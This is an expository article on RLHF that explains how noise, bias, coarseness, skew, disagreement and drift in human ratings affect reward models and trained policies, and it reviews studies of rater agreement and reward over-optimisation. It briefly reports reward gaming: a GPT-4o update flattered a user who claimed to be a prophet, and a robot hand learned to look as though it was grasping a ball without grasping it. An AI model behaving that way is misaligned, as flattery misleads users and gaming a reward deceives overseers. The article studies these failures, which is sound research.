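# How disagreement and drift among human raters affect learned policies

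## How human ratings become a policy, and the ways ratings go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a natural-sounding translation. People score the outputs, or pick the better of two, and a training procedure makes the favoured kind of output more likely. But people misread, lose concentration, want different things and change their minds, so their judgements contain errors, which training can carry into the finished system.

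Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) traces the modern form of the method to a 2017 paper in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. ChatGPT later made the method famous. The method is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program can check, so human preferences mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to measure. AI models also supply some of the judgements, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

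### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on the situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and one workable policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A reward is a number that measures how well things went. In this example, it is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average reward.

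For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole written output, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible output some probability. Training starts from a model that can already write, so the starting policy is worth preserving. No instrument measures how good an output is, so the reward has to come from human judgement. There are three common ways to turn human judgements into a reward.

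### From judgement to policy

The most direct method uses ratings as rewards. The system produces an output, a person scores it, and the algorithm makes that output more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower, in proportion to the difference. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained translation systems this way on simulated ratings that they made noisy, coarse or skewed. Because the policy is trained directly on the scores, an error in a score directly affects the update. The method also needs a new rating for every new output.

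Common practice with language models is to collect comparisons instead. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to predict which of two outputs a person would choose, and can then score any output with no person present. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one output a logistic function of the difference in scores:

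P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores, each output has an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The trainer fits the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. The formula assumes that raters are somewhat inconsistent, and fitting it requires this, because the size of a gap is estimated from how often the lower-scoring output wins. If the higher-scoring output won every time, the best-fitting gap would grow without limit.

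Reinforcement learning then trains the policy π to score well on the reward model, with a cost for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y the output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

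This problem has an exact solution. Written out, the objective is −β times the average of log[π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))]. Up to a term that does not depend on π, that is −β times the KL divergence between π and the policy

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies coincide, so this policy is the optimum. In words: take the starting probabilities, multiply each by exp(reward/β), and rescale.

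Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the starting policy produces each a third of the time. With β = 0.3, each additional 0.3 of score multiplies an output's probability relative to the others by about 2.7, so the trained policy produces A 9% of the time, B 24% and C 67%. With β = 0.1, the same 0.3 multiplies it by about 20, and the policy produces C 95% of the time. An error in a score has the same effect as a real difference, so a given error changes the policy far more when β is small.

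The third route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). In a comparison, both outputs answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and what remains fits into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss to minimise is

−average of log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

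where y⁺ is the output the rater chose, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and the average runs over the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable in training than RLHF with a reward model. Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning nonetheless continue to win out. Where rating errors are concerned, the two are close relatives. They fit the same formula to the same comparisons, and under ideal conditions they arrive at the same policy, errors included.

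### Six kinds of error

In these examples, the right scores for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows one example of each kind of error and the policy that would result from using the recorded scores as rewards, with β = 0.3 and equal starting probabilities.

| Error | Example | Recorded scores (A, B, C) | Resulting policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
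| Variance | A single noisy rating of each output | 0.36, 0.31, 0.84 | 15%, 12%, 73% |
| Coarseness | Thumbs up for anything from 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 2%, 49%, 49% |
| Skew | A harsh rater, who in effect squares the score | 0.04, 0.25, 0.64 | 10%, 19%, 71% |
| Bias | Raters add 0.4 for length, and B is long | 0.20, 0.90, 0.80 | 5%, 55%, 40% |
| Disagreement | The average of two groups with different tastes | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
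| Drift | The average of old and new ratings | 0.20, 0.65, 0.65 | 10%, 45%, 45% |

Variance is random error that scatters ratings around the right score and averages to zero. If single ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, A, the worse output, outscores B about one time in seven. Averaging four ratings per output reduces this to less than one time in fifty. When raters compare two outputs directly, the same error produces a flip rate, the share of comparisons that record the wrong winner.

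Coarseness is the loss of detail that comes from a scale with few steps. With only thumbs up and thumbs down, B and C tie, so training does not favor C over B. More ratings do not break the tie if every rater uses the same cutoff, but variance in their impressions does. If those impressions scatter by 0.2 before raters choose a thumb, A gets a thumbs up 7% of the time, B 50% and C 93%, so the average ratings rank the three correctly. Developers can also introduce coarseness after the ratings are collected. Lambert describes early work in which people marked comparisons on an eight-point scale and the developers kept only which response was preferred.

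A harsh or lenient rater produces skew by changing the distances between outputs while keeping their order. The rater in the table is harsh, and a lenient one who in effect takes square roots would give 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. C stays on top in both cases, but its share rises from 67% to 71% with the harsh rater and falls to 57% with the lenient one. The skew disappears when a consistent rater is asked for comparisons, because a comparison records only the order.

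Bias is error that does not average to zero and favours some feature of the output other than its quality. Lambert's examples of features that sway people include length, formatting, flattery and an answer's opening words. In the table, length leads the policy to favour B. A thousand more ratings from the same people would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score, 0.9.

Disagreement means that different raters judge the same output differently, whether by mistake or because they value different things. Suppose half of them rate A, B and C at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, and the other half rate them at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the policy looks free of error, even though no rater gave B 0.5. But the first group prefers B, and a policy trained only on that group's ratings would produce B 63% of the time. If a dataset does not record who gave each rating,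 a split like this is easy to mistake for variance.

Drift is change over time in how people would judge the same output. Suppose C recommends something that has since gone out of date, and raters who used to give B and C 0.5 and 0.8 now give them 0.8 and 0.5. Pooling the old and new ratings produces a tie, which matches neither the old view nor the present one. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list new information, a changing population of raters and cultural trends among the causes of drift. They also point out that standard reward models and DPO assume fixed preferences, so training treats a real change of mind as label noise.

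Whether a rating error is harmful depends mostly on whether it changes only how much data training needs or also which policy is best under the learned reward. Pure variance in scores changes only the amount of data needed, while bias changes which policy is best. Coarseness, skew, disagreement and drift can have either effect, depending on the training method and on what the dataset records about who judged and when.

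### Over-optimisation and simulated raters

The harm a wrong reward does also depends on how strongly training optimises for it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the learned reward, while quality by people's own standards improves for a time and then often gets worse. This is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the measure itself is flawed. One familiar flaw is that it rewards flattery. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data which overweights supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour.

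Measuring over-optimisation with human judgements would take an enormous number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The policy was then optimised against the smaller models and scored by the gold model. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b,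 and further optimisation lowers it.

The labels in that experiment contained no mistakes, because the output with the higher gold score won every comparison. An imperfect reward model is therefore enough to cause over-optimisation, even when raters make no mistakes. To study the effect of bad raters, an experimenter can distort the gold scores, train on the distorted scores, and evaluate the policy with the original ones. Comparing this policy with one trained on undistorted scores shows how much the distortion lowered the policy's gold score.

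Gao and colleagues also worked out what pure noise should do. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. If an output's learned reward is above average by some amount, its expected gold score is above average by only a fraction of that amount, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction shrinks as noise grows but never reaches zero, so under these assumptions selecting harder keeps helping, but less efficiently. If the gold score starts to fall, there must be another explanation, either noise with a different distribution or a reward model that has learned, say, that longer is better and applies that rule to lengths where it no longer holds.

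Simulated raters that agree well with people can still give misleading results about training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as raters and compared them with paid crowdworkers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%). Yet policies trained and judged on its labels showed no over-optimisation, while those trained on human labels did. Over-optimisation appeared in simulation once the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and was strongest when they also drew the labels from 13 different simulated raters. They hypothesise that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse. With this variability included, the simulation ranked training methods in almost the same order as human data did (a rank correlation of 0.98).

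Even a simulator that passes such a check contains only the errors its designers put in. Nguyen and colleagues made the noise depend only on an output's score, and acknowledged that real noise probably depends on the input as well. A gold model cannot represent the gap between what raters mark as good and what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball without grasping it. Only studies of people can show which of these faults real raters have and how large they are.

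## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often pick different winners, and one person who sees the pair again a few days later may reverse the first choice. Few people change their tastes within days, so a reversal mostly reflects random variation in that person's judgment. This variation also lowers agreement between raters, which drops further when people use the scale differently or value different things. A bias that all raters share, such as favouring long answers, lowers neither kind of agreement.

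In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, if each choice independently departs from what the person would usually choose with probability p, two choices match with probability (1 − p)² + p². A match rate of 68% then gives p = 0.2. The researchers had deliberately picked pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical responses don't explain the inconsistency. They then trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, which were 291 of 821 judgments.

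### Correcting for chance

Most studies of preference data report the percentage of comparisons on which two people agree. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, list earlier figures of 73–77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless answers, and 60% for music. But two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

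which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With chance at 50%, an agreement of 63% becomes 0.26 and one of 77% becomes 0.54.

Chance agreement can be much higher than half, because it depends on how often raters use each label. If two people each mark nine answers in ten as harmless without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two raters, estimating it from how often each rater uses each label. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people working in pairs judged whether AI responses violated a given rule. They agreed on 88.9% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.76, which implies chance agreement of about 54%.

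Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to scales on which some disagreements are worse than others:

α = 1 − (average disagreement on the same item) / (average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset)

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. A closely related measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items as the raters see them, rather than from differences between raters or from error.

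Ties complicate all of these numbers. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person picked a winner and the other called a tie, which is a much milder problem for training than a reversed preference.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Many researchers assume that people judge more reliably when they compare two outputs than when they score one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this assumption for translation in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site had disappointing results, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

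The new study used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 to 5. Fourteen students instead picked the better translation in each pair or marked no preference. Both groups saw a quarter of the items twice. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each method.

| Judgements included | 5-point ratings | Comparisons |
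|---|---|---|
| Between raters, everyone | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Between raters, most self-consistent people only | 0.51 (8 of 16) | 0.39 (5 of 14) |
| Between raters, most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Within one rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

In a later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) cite inter-rater agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, and call the belief that comparisons are more reliable false for machine translation. That seems too strong, because the figures cover only the most self-consistent raters, with a different cut-off for each group, and only five people remain in the comparison group. Among all raters, agreement is about the same for both methods.

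Standardising subtracts each rater's average score and divides by that rater's spread. This removes differences in harshness and leniency and raises agreement on ratings from 0.23 to 0.28. Comparisons can't be standardised this way. When the most disputed items are removed, agreement is slightly higher on comparisons than on ratings, but removing disputed items raises agreement almost by definition. The students were also somewhat more consistent with themselves on comparisons, though with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

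Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and a policy on each reward model. They scored the policies with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The starting policy scored 27.0. Training on ratings raised this to 28.1 and training on comparisons to 27.8. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled the agreement between raters, but the policy trained on ratings still scored 28.1.

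Another version of the experiment used simulated judgements, computed from reference translations for the same 800 outputs. The policies reached 28.2 BLEU with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons, so human error lowered the scores by at most about 0.1 BLEU here. Comparisons still did worse without human raters, so unreliable raters cannot be the main reason for the gap. The small number of rated translations limited the policies much more. With unlimited clean scores for new outputs, the policy reached 32.5 BLEU.

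Experts judging paintings, however, agreed more on comparisons than on ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on composition, brush technique and three other dimensions, first with scores from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, by comparing the same paintings in pairs. After the researchers converted the scores into comparisons, alpha was 0.31 for ratings and 0.37 for direct comparisons. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.3 to 3.7. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that eight people judging captions agreed more on comparisons.

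Experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, but the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. A ranking based on three experts' ratings correlated 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. A ranking based on one expert's comparisons correlated 0.86 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons, and those comparisons took about five times as long to collect as the three experts' ratings. This overstates the case for ratings, because three experts out of five will resemble the full panel more than one does. Still, a project with a fixed amount of expert time might do better with more raters than with more comparisons.

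Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears if one ignores the filtered figures, since the translation study then shows a tie and the painting study a modest lead for comparisons. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) falls in between. Its professional translators judged the same material in three ways. When they marked the errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. Picking the better of two translations gave 0.24 for both language pairs, and marking errors in two translations side by side gave 0.25 and 0.36. The advantage of seeing two outputs together therefore depends on what people do with them. When translators marked errors side by side, they were far more likely to mark the same error in both translations instead of only one.

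Agreement probably also depends on which items raters compare. Song and colleagues compared systems of similar quality, and the students in the 2018 study complained about pairs that were similar or similarly bad. The painting experts compared half of all possible pairs within each category, so they must have seen many pairs with an obvious winner.

In the 2018 study, alpha also measures something different for ratings than for comparisons. The ratings cover translations of many different sentences, so two students can raise alpha by both scoring the translation of a tangled sentence lower than that of a simple one. Each comparison involved two translations of the same sentence, so agreement about which sentences are hard could not raise alpha in the same way. Such agreement is of little use to a policy, which has to choose between outputs for the same prompt. Both the painting study and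 Song and colleagues removed this advantage by converting individual scores into comparisons before computing alpha, and both found higher agreement for direct comparisons.

Ratings and comparisons can also disagree about which output is better. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 and human comparisons for the same 500 pairs of AI responses. The two methods produced the same result in only 40.6% of cases. Chance would produce 33% agreement, given how often each method resulted in a tie or a win for either side, so the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.11.

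Most mismatches between ratings and comparisons involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while in 14% the two methods produced opposite winners. Those contradictions made up about a third of the pairs where both methods produced a winner. Thirteen people gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people explains an unknown part of the mismatch. The rest may come from attention to different qualities. In one example, the people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who scored them marked the dense one down for ignoring the instructions.

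The same study trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, because there was too little human data, and used each to pick the best of 64 outputs. When people compared these outputs with a reference model's, the comparison-trained policy's win rate was 11.2 percentage points above the original system's, and the rating-trained policy's was 5.3 points above. When people instead scored outputs one at a time, the rating-trained policy came out slightly ahead, with a gain of 5.0 points to the comparison-trained policy's 4.3.

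### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters changes the target of training if those raters also judge differently on average. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, present evidence from two public datasets that they do. In PRISM, 1,500 people rated the replies in their own conversations with language models on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

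PRISM reports 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. The average gap was 35 points, and one person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Because the 44 cases include only gaps of at least 15 points, they don't show how often people rate identical items inconsistently.

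The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot. The classification relies on the researchers' own view of whether an exchange gave anyone a basis for an opinion. Bored raters and raters without an opinion would give much the same scores.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so it compares the scores one person gave to prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. In one extreme case, the same person scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and 0.

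The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

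Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more than symmetric noise, and that weighting raters equally makes the labels more lenient. But part of the pattern could be a side effect of the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency also selects severe raters. Either way, a developer who applies such a filter changes the standard of harm as well as reducing noise.

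The researchers did not test how this affects a trained model, and they call the effect on reward models an open question. The 2018 translation result gives little reason to expect a large benefit, but people disagree less about translation quality than about harm, and the translation ratings may not have been lopsided in the same way.

Few outsiders can check how consistent raters are with themselves in the data behind current systems. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer releases. Developers could measure self-consistency with little extra labeling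 by repeating a few items in each batch, but the published figures come mostly from small academic studies, whose raters and tasks may not resemble commercial ones.

### What averaging removes

Instead of removing people, a developer can average over more of them. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variance comes from differences between outputs and 70% from error. Averaging five independent ratings keeps the first part and divides the second by five, so the reliability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 0.68. For k raters with single-rater reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

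reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If a single rater's reliability is r = 0.3, averaging the scores of two raters raises it to 0.46, ten to 0.81 and twenty to 0.90. This reliability is the same fraction as the real share of an apparent gain in Gao and colleagues' analysis of pure noise.

The value of 0.3 is realistic. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 exchanges from PRISM and had 94 people rate two responses to each, either as text or as synthetic speech. The single-rater ICC was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging three or four raters gave moderate reliability by the usual rules of thumb, and averaging about nine gave 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. The nine-rater figures match the formula's predictions but do not test it, because they come from the same variance estimates as the single-rater figures.

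The formula may also explain why filtering did so little in the translation study. If every rater judged every item and alpha is treated as single-rater reliability, then for ratings, the average of sixteen people with an alpha of 0.28 has a reliability of 0.86, and the average of the eight most consistent, with an alpha of 0.51, has 0.89. For comparisons, the average of fourteen people with an alpha of 0.24 has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of the best five, with an alpha of 0.39, has only 0.76. Filtering raises alpha but leaves fewer raters to average, and the two effects nearly cancel. The reward models' correlation with translation quality changed in the same directions after filtering, rising from 0.219 to 0.234 for ratings and falling from 0.131 to 0.126 for comparisons, but these changes are too small to confirm the explanation.

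All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose a third of the 0.3 comes from a shared preference for long answers. The single-rater reliability is still 0.3 and the five-rater reliability is still 0.68, because any difference that raters agree on counts as real. With enough raters, the reliability approaches 1, but a third of the variance in the average rating is still due to length.

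Broukhim and colleagues found that raters favoured whichever response came second. Because the order varied from person to person, averaging their ratings tends to cancel this bias. Raters also gave longer responses higher scores, especially in text, and averaging does not remove the length bias.

Even two fairly reliable panels can prefer different responses. When the researchers averaged about nine ratings per response, the text and audio panels preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Some of this disagreement is noise that remains after averaging. Two close responses are harder to tell apart than the reliability of individual scores suggests, and the panels agreed more often when the gap was large. But each panel's preferences varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would produce. Adding raters would make each panel's choice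 more certain, but it would not settle which panel a policy should learn from.

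## Variance, coarseness and skew in scores used as rewards

Averaging ratings across a panel evens out random errors before training starts. When ratings serve directly as rewards, training can also average out these errors, because each update combines the ratings of many outputs. The errors then slow learning without changing its direction. The effects of coarse and skewed scales are harder to judge, because the same distortion can be harmless for one policy and make training favour the wrong behaviour for another.

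### Why random error averages out

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. For a single prompt, if r(y) is the right score for output y, that direction is

g = average of r(y) · ∇log π(y)

The average is over the policy's outputs, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Nobody can rate every possible output, so the learner samples a few, collects a rating for each, and averages the products of each rating and its ∇log π(y).

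Suppose the rater records r(y) + e instead of r(y), and the error e averages to zero for every output. The expected update becomes

average of (r(y) + e) · ∇log π(y) = g + average of e · ∇log π(y)

For any particular output, ∇log π(y) is fixed and e averages to zero, so their product averages to zero too. The last term vanishes and the expected update is still g. But the error increases the variance of each update by σ²/K times the average squared length of ∇log π(y), where σ² is the error variance and K is the number of sampled outputs. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a general version for tasks with many steps.

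Averaging m independent ratings of each output divides σ² by m. A baseline, which is a number the learner subtracts from every rating, reduces a different part of the variance. It does not change the expected update, because the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. The probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase for some outputs is offset by decreases for others.

Suppose a policy produces outputs B and C half the time each, and their correct scores are 0.5 and 0.8. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of producing C, so ∇log π is 0.5 for C and −0.5 for B. If raters give the correct scores, a sample of C gives an update of 0.40 and a sample of B gives −0.25. The average update is 0.075, which makes C more likely, but half of the updates make C less likely. After subtracting a baseline of 0.65 from the scores, both samples give an update of 0.075.

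Rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 add a scatter of 0.1 to each update, with or without the baseline. Reducing the standard error to half the true gradient takes about 82 rated outputs without the baseline and about 7 with it. Collecting four ratings per output, with the baseline, reduces this to 2 outputs but saves no ratings, since those 2 outputs require 8.

Timor and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed budget. If the error variance falls in proportion to the money spent on each output, as it does when a developer pays for more independent raters, rating error adds the same noise to the update whether the developer buys many ratings of a few outputs or one rating each of many. But more outputs reduce the scatter from sampling, so single ratings are better if new outputs are cheap. Several ratings per output make more sense when outputs are expensive to produce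 or the dataset is fixed.

This all assumes that the error averages to zero for each output. If it doesn't, the expected squared error of the update is the sum of a variance term, which shrinks as the number of sampled outputs K grows, and a bias term, which does not depend on K. A rater who adds 0.1 to every score still does no harm, because a constant acts like a baseline. Bias changes the direction of learning only if it differs between outputs.

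Cutting scores off at the ends of a scale creates such a bias from variance alone. Suppose raters' impressions of one output scatter around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.4, because the output is hard to judge, and their impressions of another scatter around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, every impression above 1 is recorded as 1, while most of the low impressions are unchanged. The average recorded score is then about 0.82 for the first output and 0.90 for the second, so the better output ranks lower, and collecting more ratings makes this wrong ranking more consistent.

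### A translation system with simulated raters

In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each kind of distortion harms a policy that learns from scores. They first trained small neural networks to translate TED talks into English, on about 186,000 sentence pairs for German and 190,000 for Chinese. They then trained the networks on scores instead of reference translations, using roughly 165,000 sentences in each language. More than 95% of these had already appeared in the first stage. The network produced one translation per sentence and received one score for it. The gold score was sentence-level BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1.

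The learner was an advantage actor-critic, which trains two networks together. The policy samples a translation word by word, and the critic predicts the final score from the source sentence and the words chosen so far. Training makes each chosen word more likely if the actual score exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short, so the critic provides a baseline that adapts to the sentence and the position within it. The critic learns by minimising its squared error against the ratings. Predicting the average rating minimises that error, so rating errors that average to zero don't bias the critic either. An earlier design, whose critic estimated the value of every possible next word, gave no reasonable results, which the researchers attribute partly to overestimated values for rarely chosen words.

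They distorted the gold score s in three ways, one at a time:

| Distortion | Score that the learner receives | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Coarseness | round(g·s)/g, which has g + 1 possible values | g from 1 to 10 |
| Variance | a draw from a bell curve with mean s and variance λ·σ(s)² | λ from 0.1 to 5 |
| Skew | s^ρ, harsh for ρ above 1 and lenient below 1 | ρ from 0.25 to 4 |

The function σ(s) came from human ratings of 7,200 machine translations. Several crowdworkers rated each translation from 0 to 100 on how well it conveyed the meaning of a reference. The researchers treated the average rating as the truth and fitted two straight lines to the spread around it: σ = 0.64s − 0.02 for averages below 50, and σ = 67 − 0.67s above. The spread peaks at more than 30 points in the middle of the scale and shrinks towards the ends, where raters have less room to differ. Setting λ to 1 reproduces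 the human variance.

One pass of training on undistorted scores raised the average sentence score from 38.3 to 41.1 out of 100 for German and from 32.8 to 33.9 for Chinese. These gains are small next to the noise in human scores, which has a fitted standard deviation of about 24 points at a score of 38.

Variance reduced the gain the most. The gain was unaffected at about 20% of the human variance, but it shrank by about 30% in both languages at the full human level. Beyond that it shrank quickly, although the systems still ended up better than they started. Coarseness had no effect on the gain as long as the scale had at least six steps. With fewer steps the gain fell steadily, but according to the paper even a two-step scale produced an improvement of at least a point. For Chinese, that would be nearly all of the 1.08-point gain from undistorted scores.

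In most settings, skew left at least 90% of the gain intact. Lenient raters had no effect on the gain for Chinese and reduced the gain for German by 7%. The exception was the harshest rater (ρ = 4), who reduced the gain for Chinese by up to 35%. The distortions affected BLEU on unseen test sentences in a similar pattern; the undistorted gains there were 1.8 and 0.9 points.

The 30% loss from variance probably overstates the lasting harm. The main measure is the average score of the translations sampled during the single training pass, so a system that learns the same thing more slowly scores lower. The derivation above implies that more data would recover much of the difference. The researchers ran five passes, which more than doubled the German gain to 6.7 points, but they report five-pass results only for undistorted scores.

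The simulation also matches human ratings less closely than it appears to. BLEU is a different scale from crowdworkers' ratings of meaning. A translation that people rate at 80 may have a BLEU score of 40, and the simulation then gives it the large spread that people show around a rating of 40. The formula also doesn't cut scores off at the ends of the scale, so the simulation includes the variance of human ratings but not the bias that a bounded scale adds.

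### When skew favours the wrong policy

Skew keeps individual outputs in the right order but can change the order of policies' average scores, so it can mislead a policy-gradient method, which maximises an average. Suppose policy A always scores 0.5, while policy B scores 0.9 or 0 with equal chance. A has the better average, 0.50 against 0.45. If a harsh rater reports the fourth power of each score, A's reward is 0.06, while B's is 0.66 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.33. Training on these ratings therefore favours B, and collecting more of them doesn't correct the error.

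Harsh raters, who report the fourth power of a score, favour gambles because this stretches differences at the top of the scale and squeezes those at the bottom. Lenient raters favour caution because reporting the square root has the opposite effect. For example, a lenient rater gives 0.63 to a policy that always scores 0.4 and only 0.47 to policy B, though B is better.

Distorting the scores without changing their order does not change which policy is best if each output has one fixed score, the policy is free to choose the best output for each prompt, and no KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Under these conditions, the best policy always produces the top-scoring output, which is the same on any scale that preserves order. Skew can still affect how quickly training reaches that policy.

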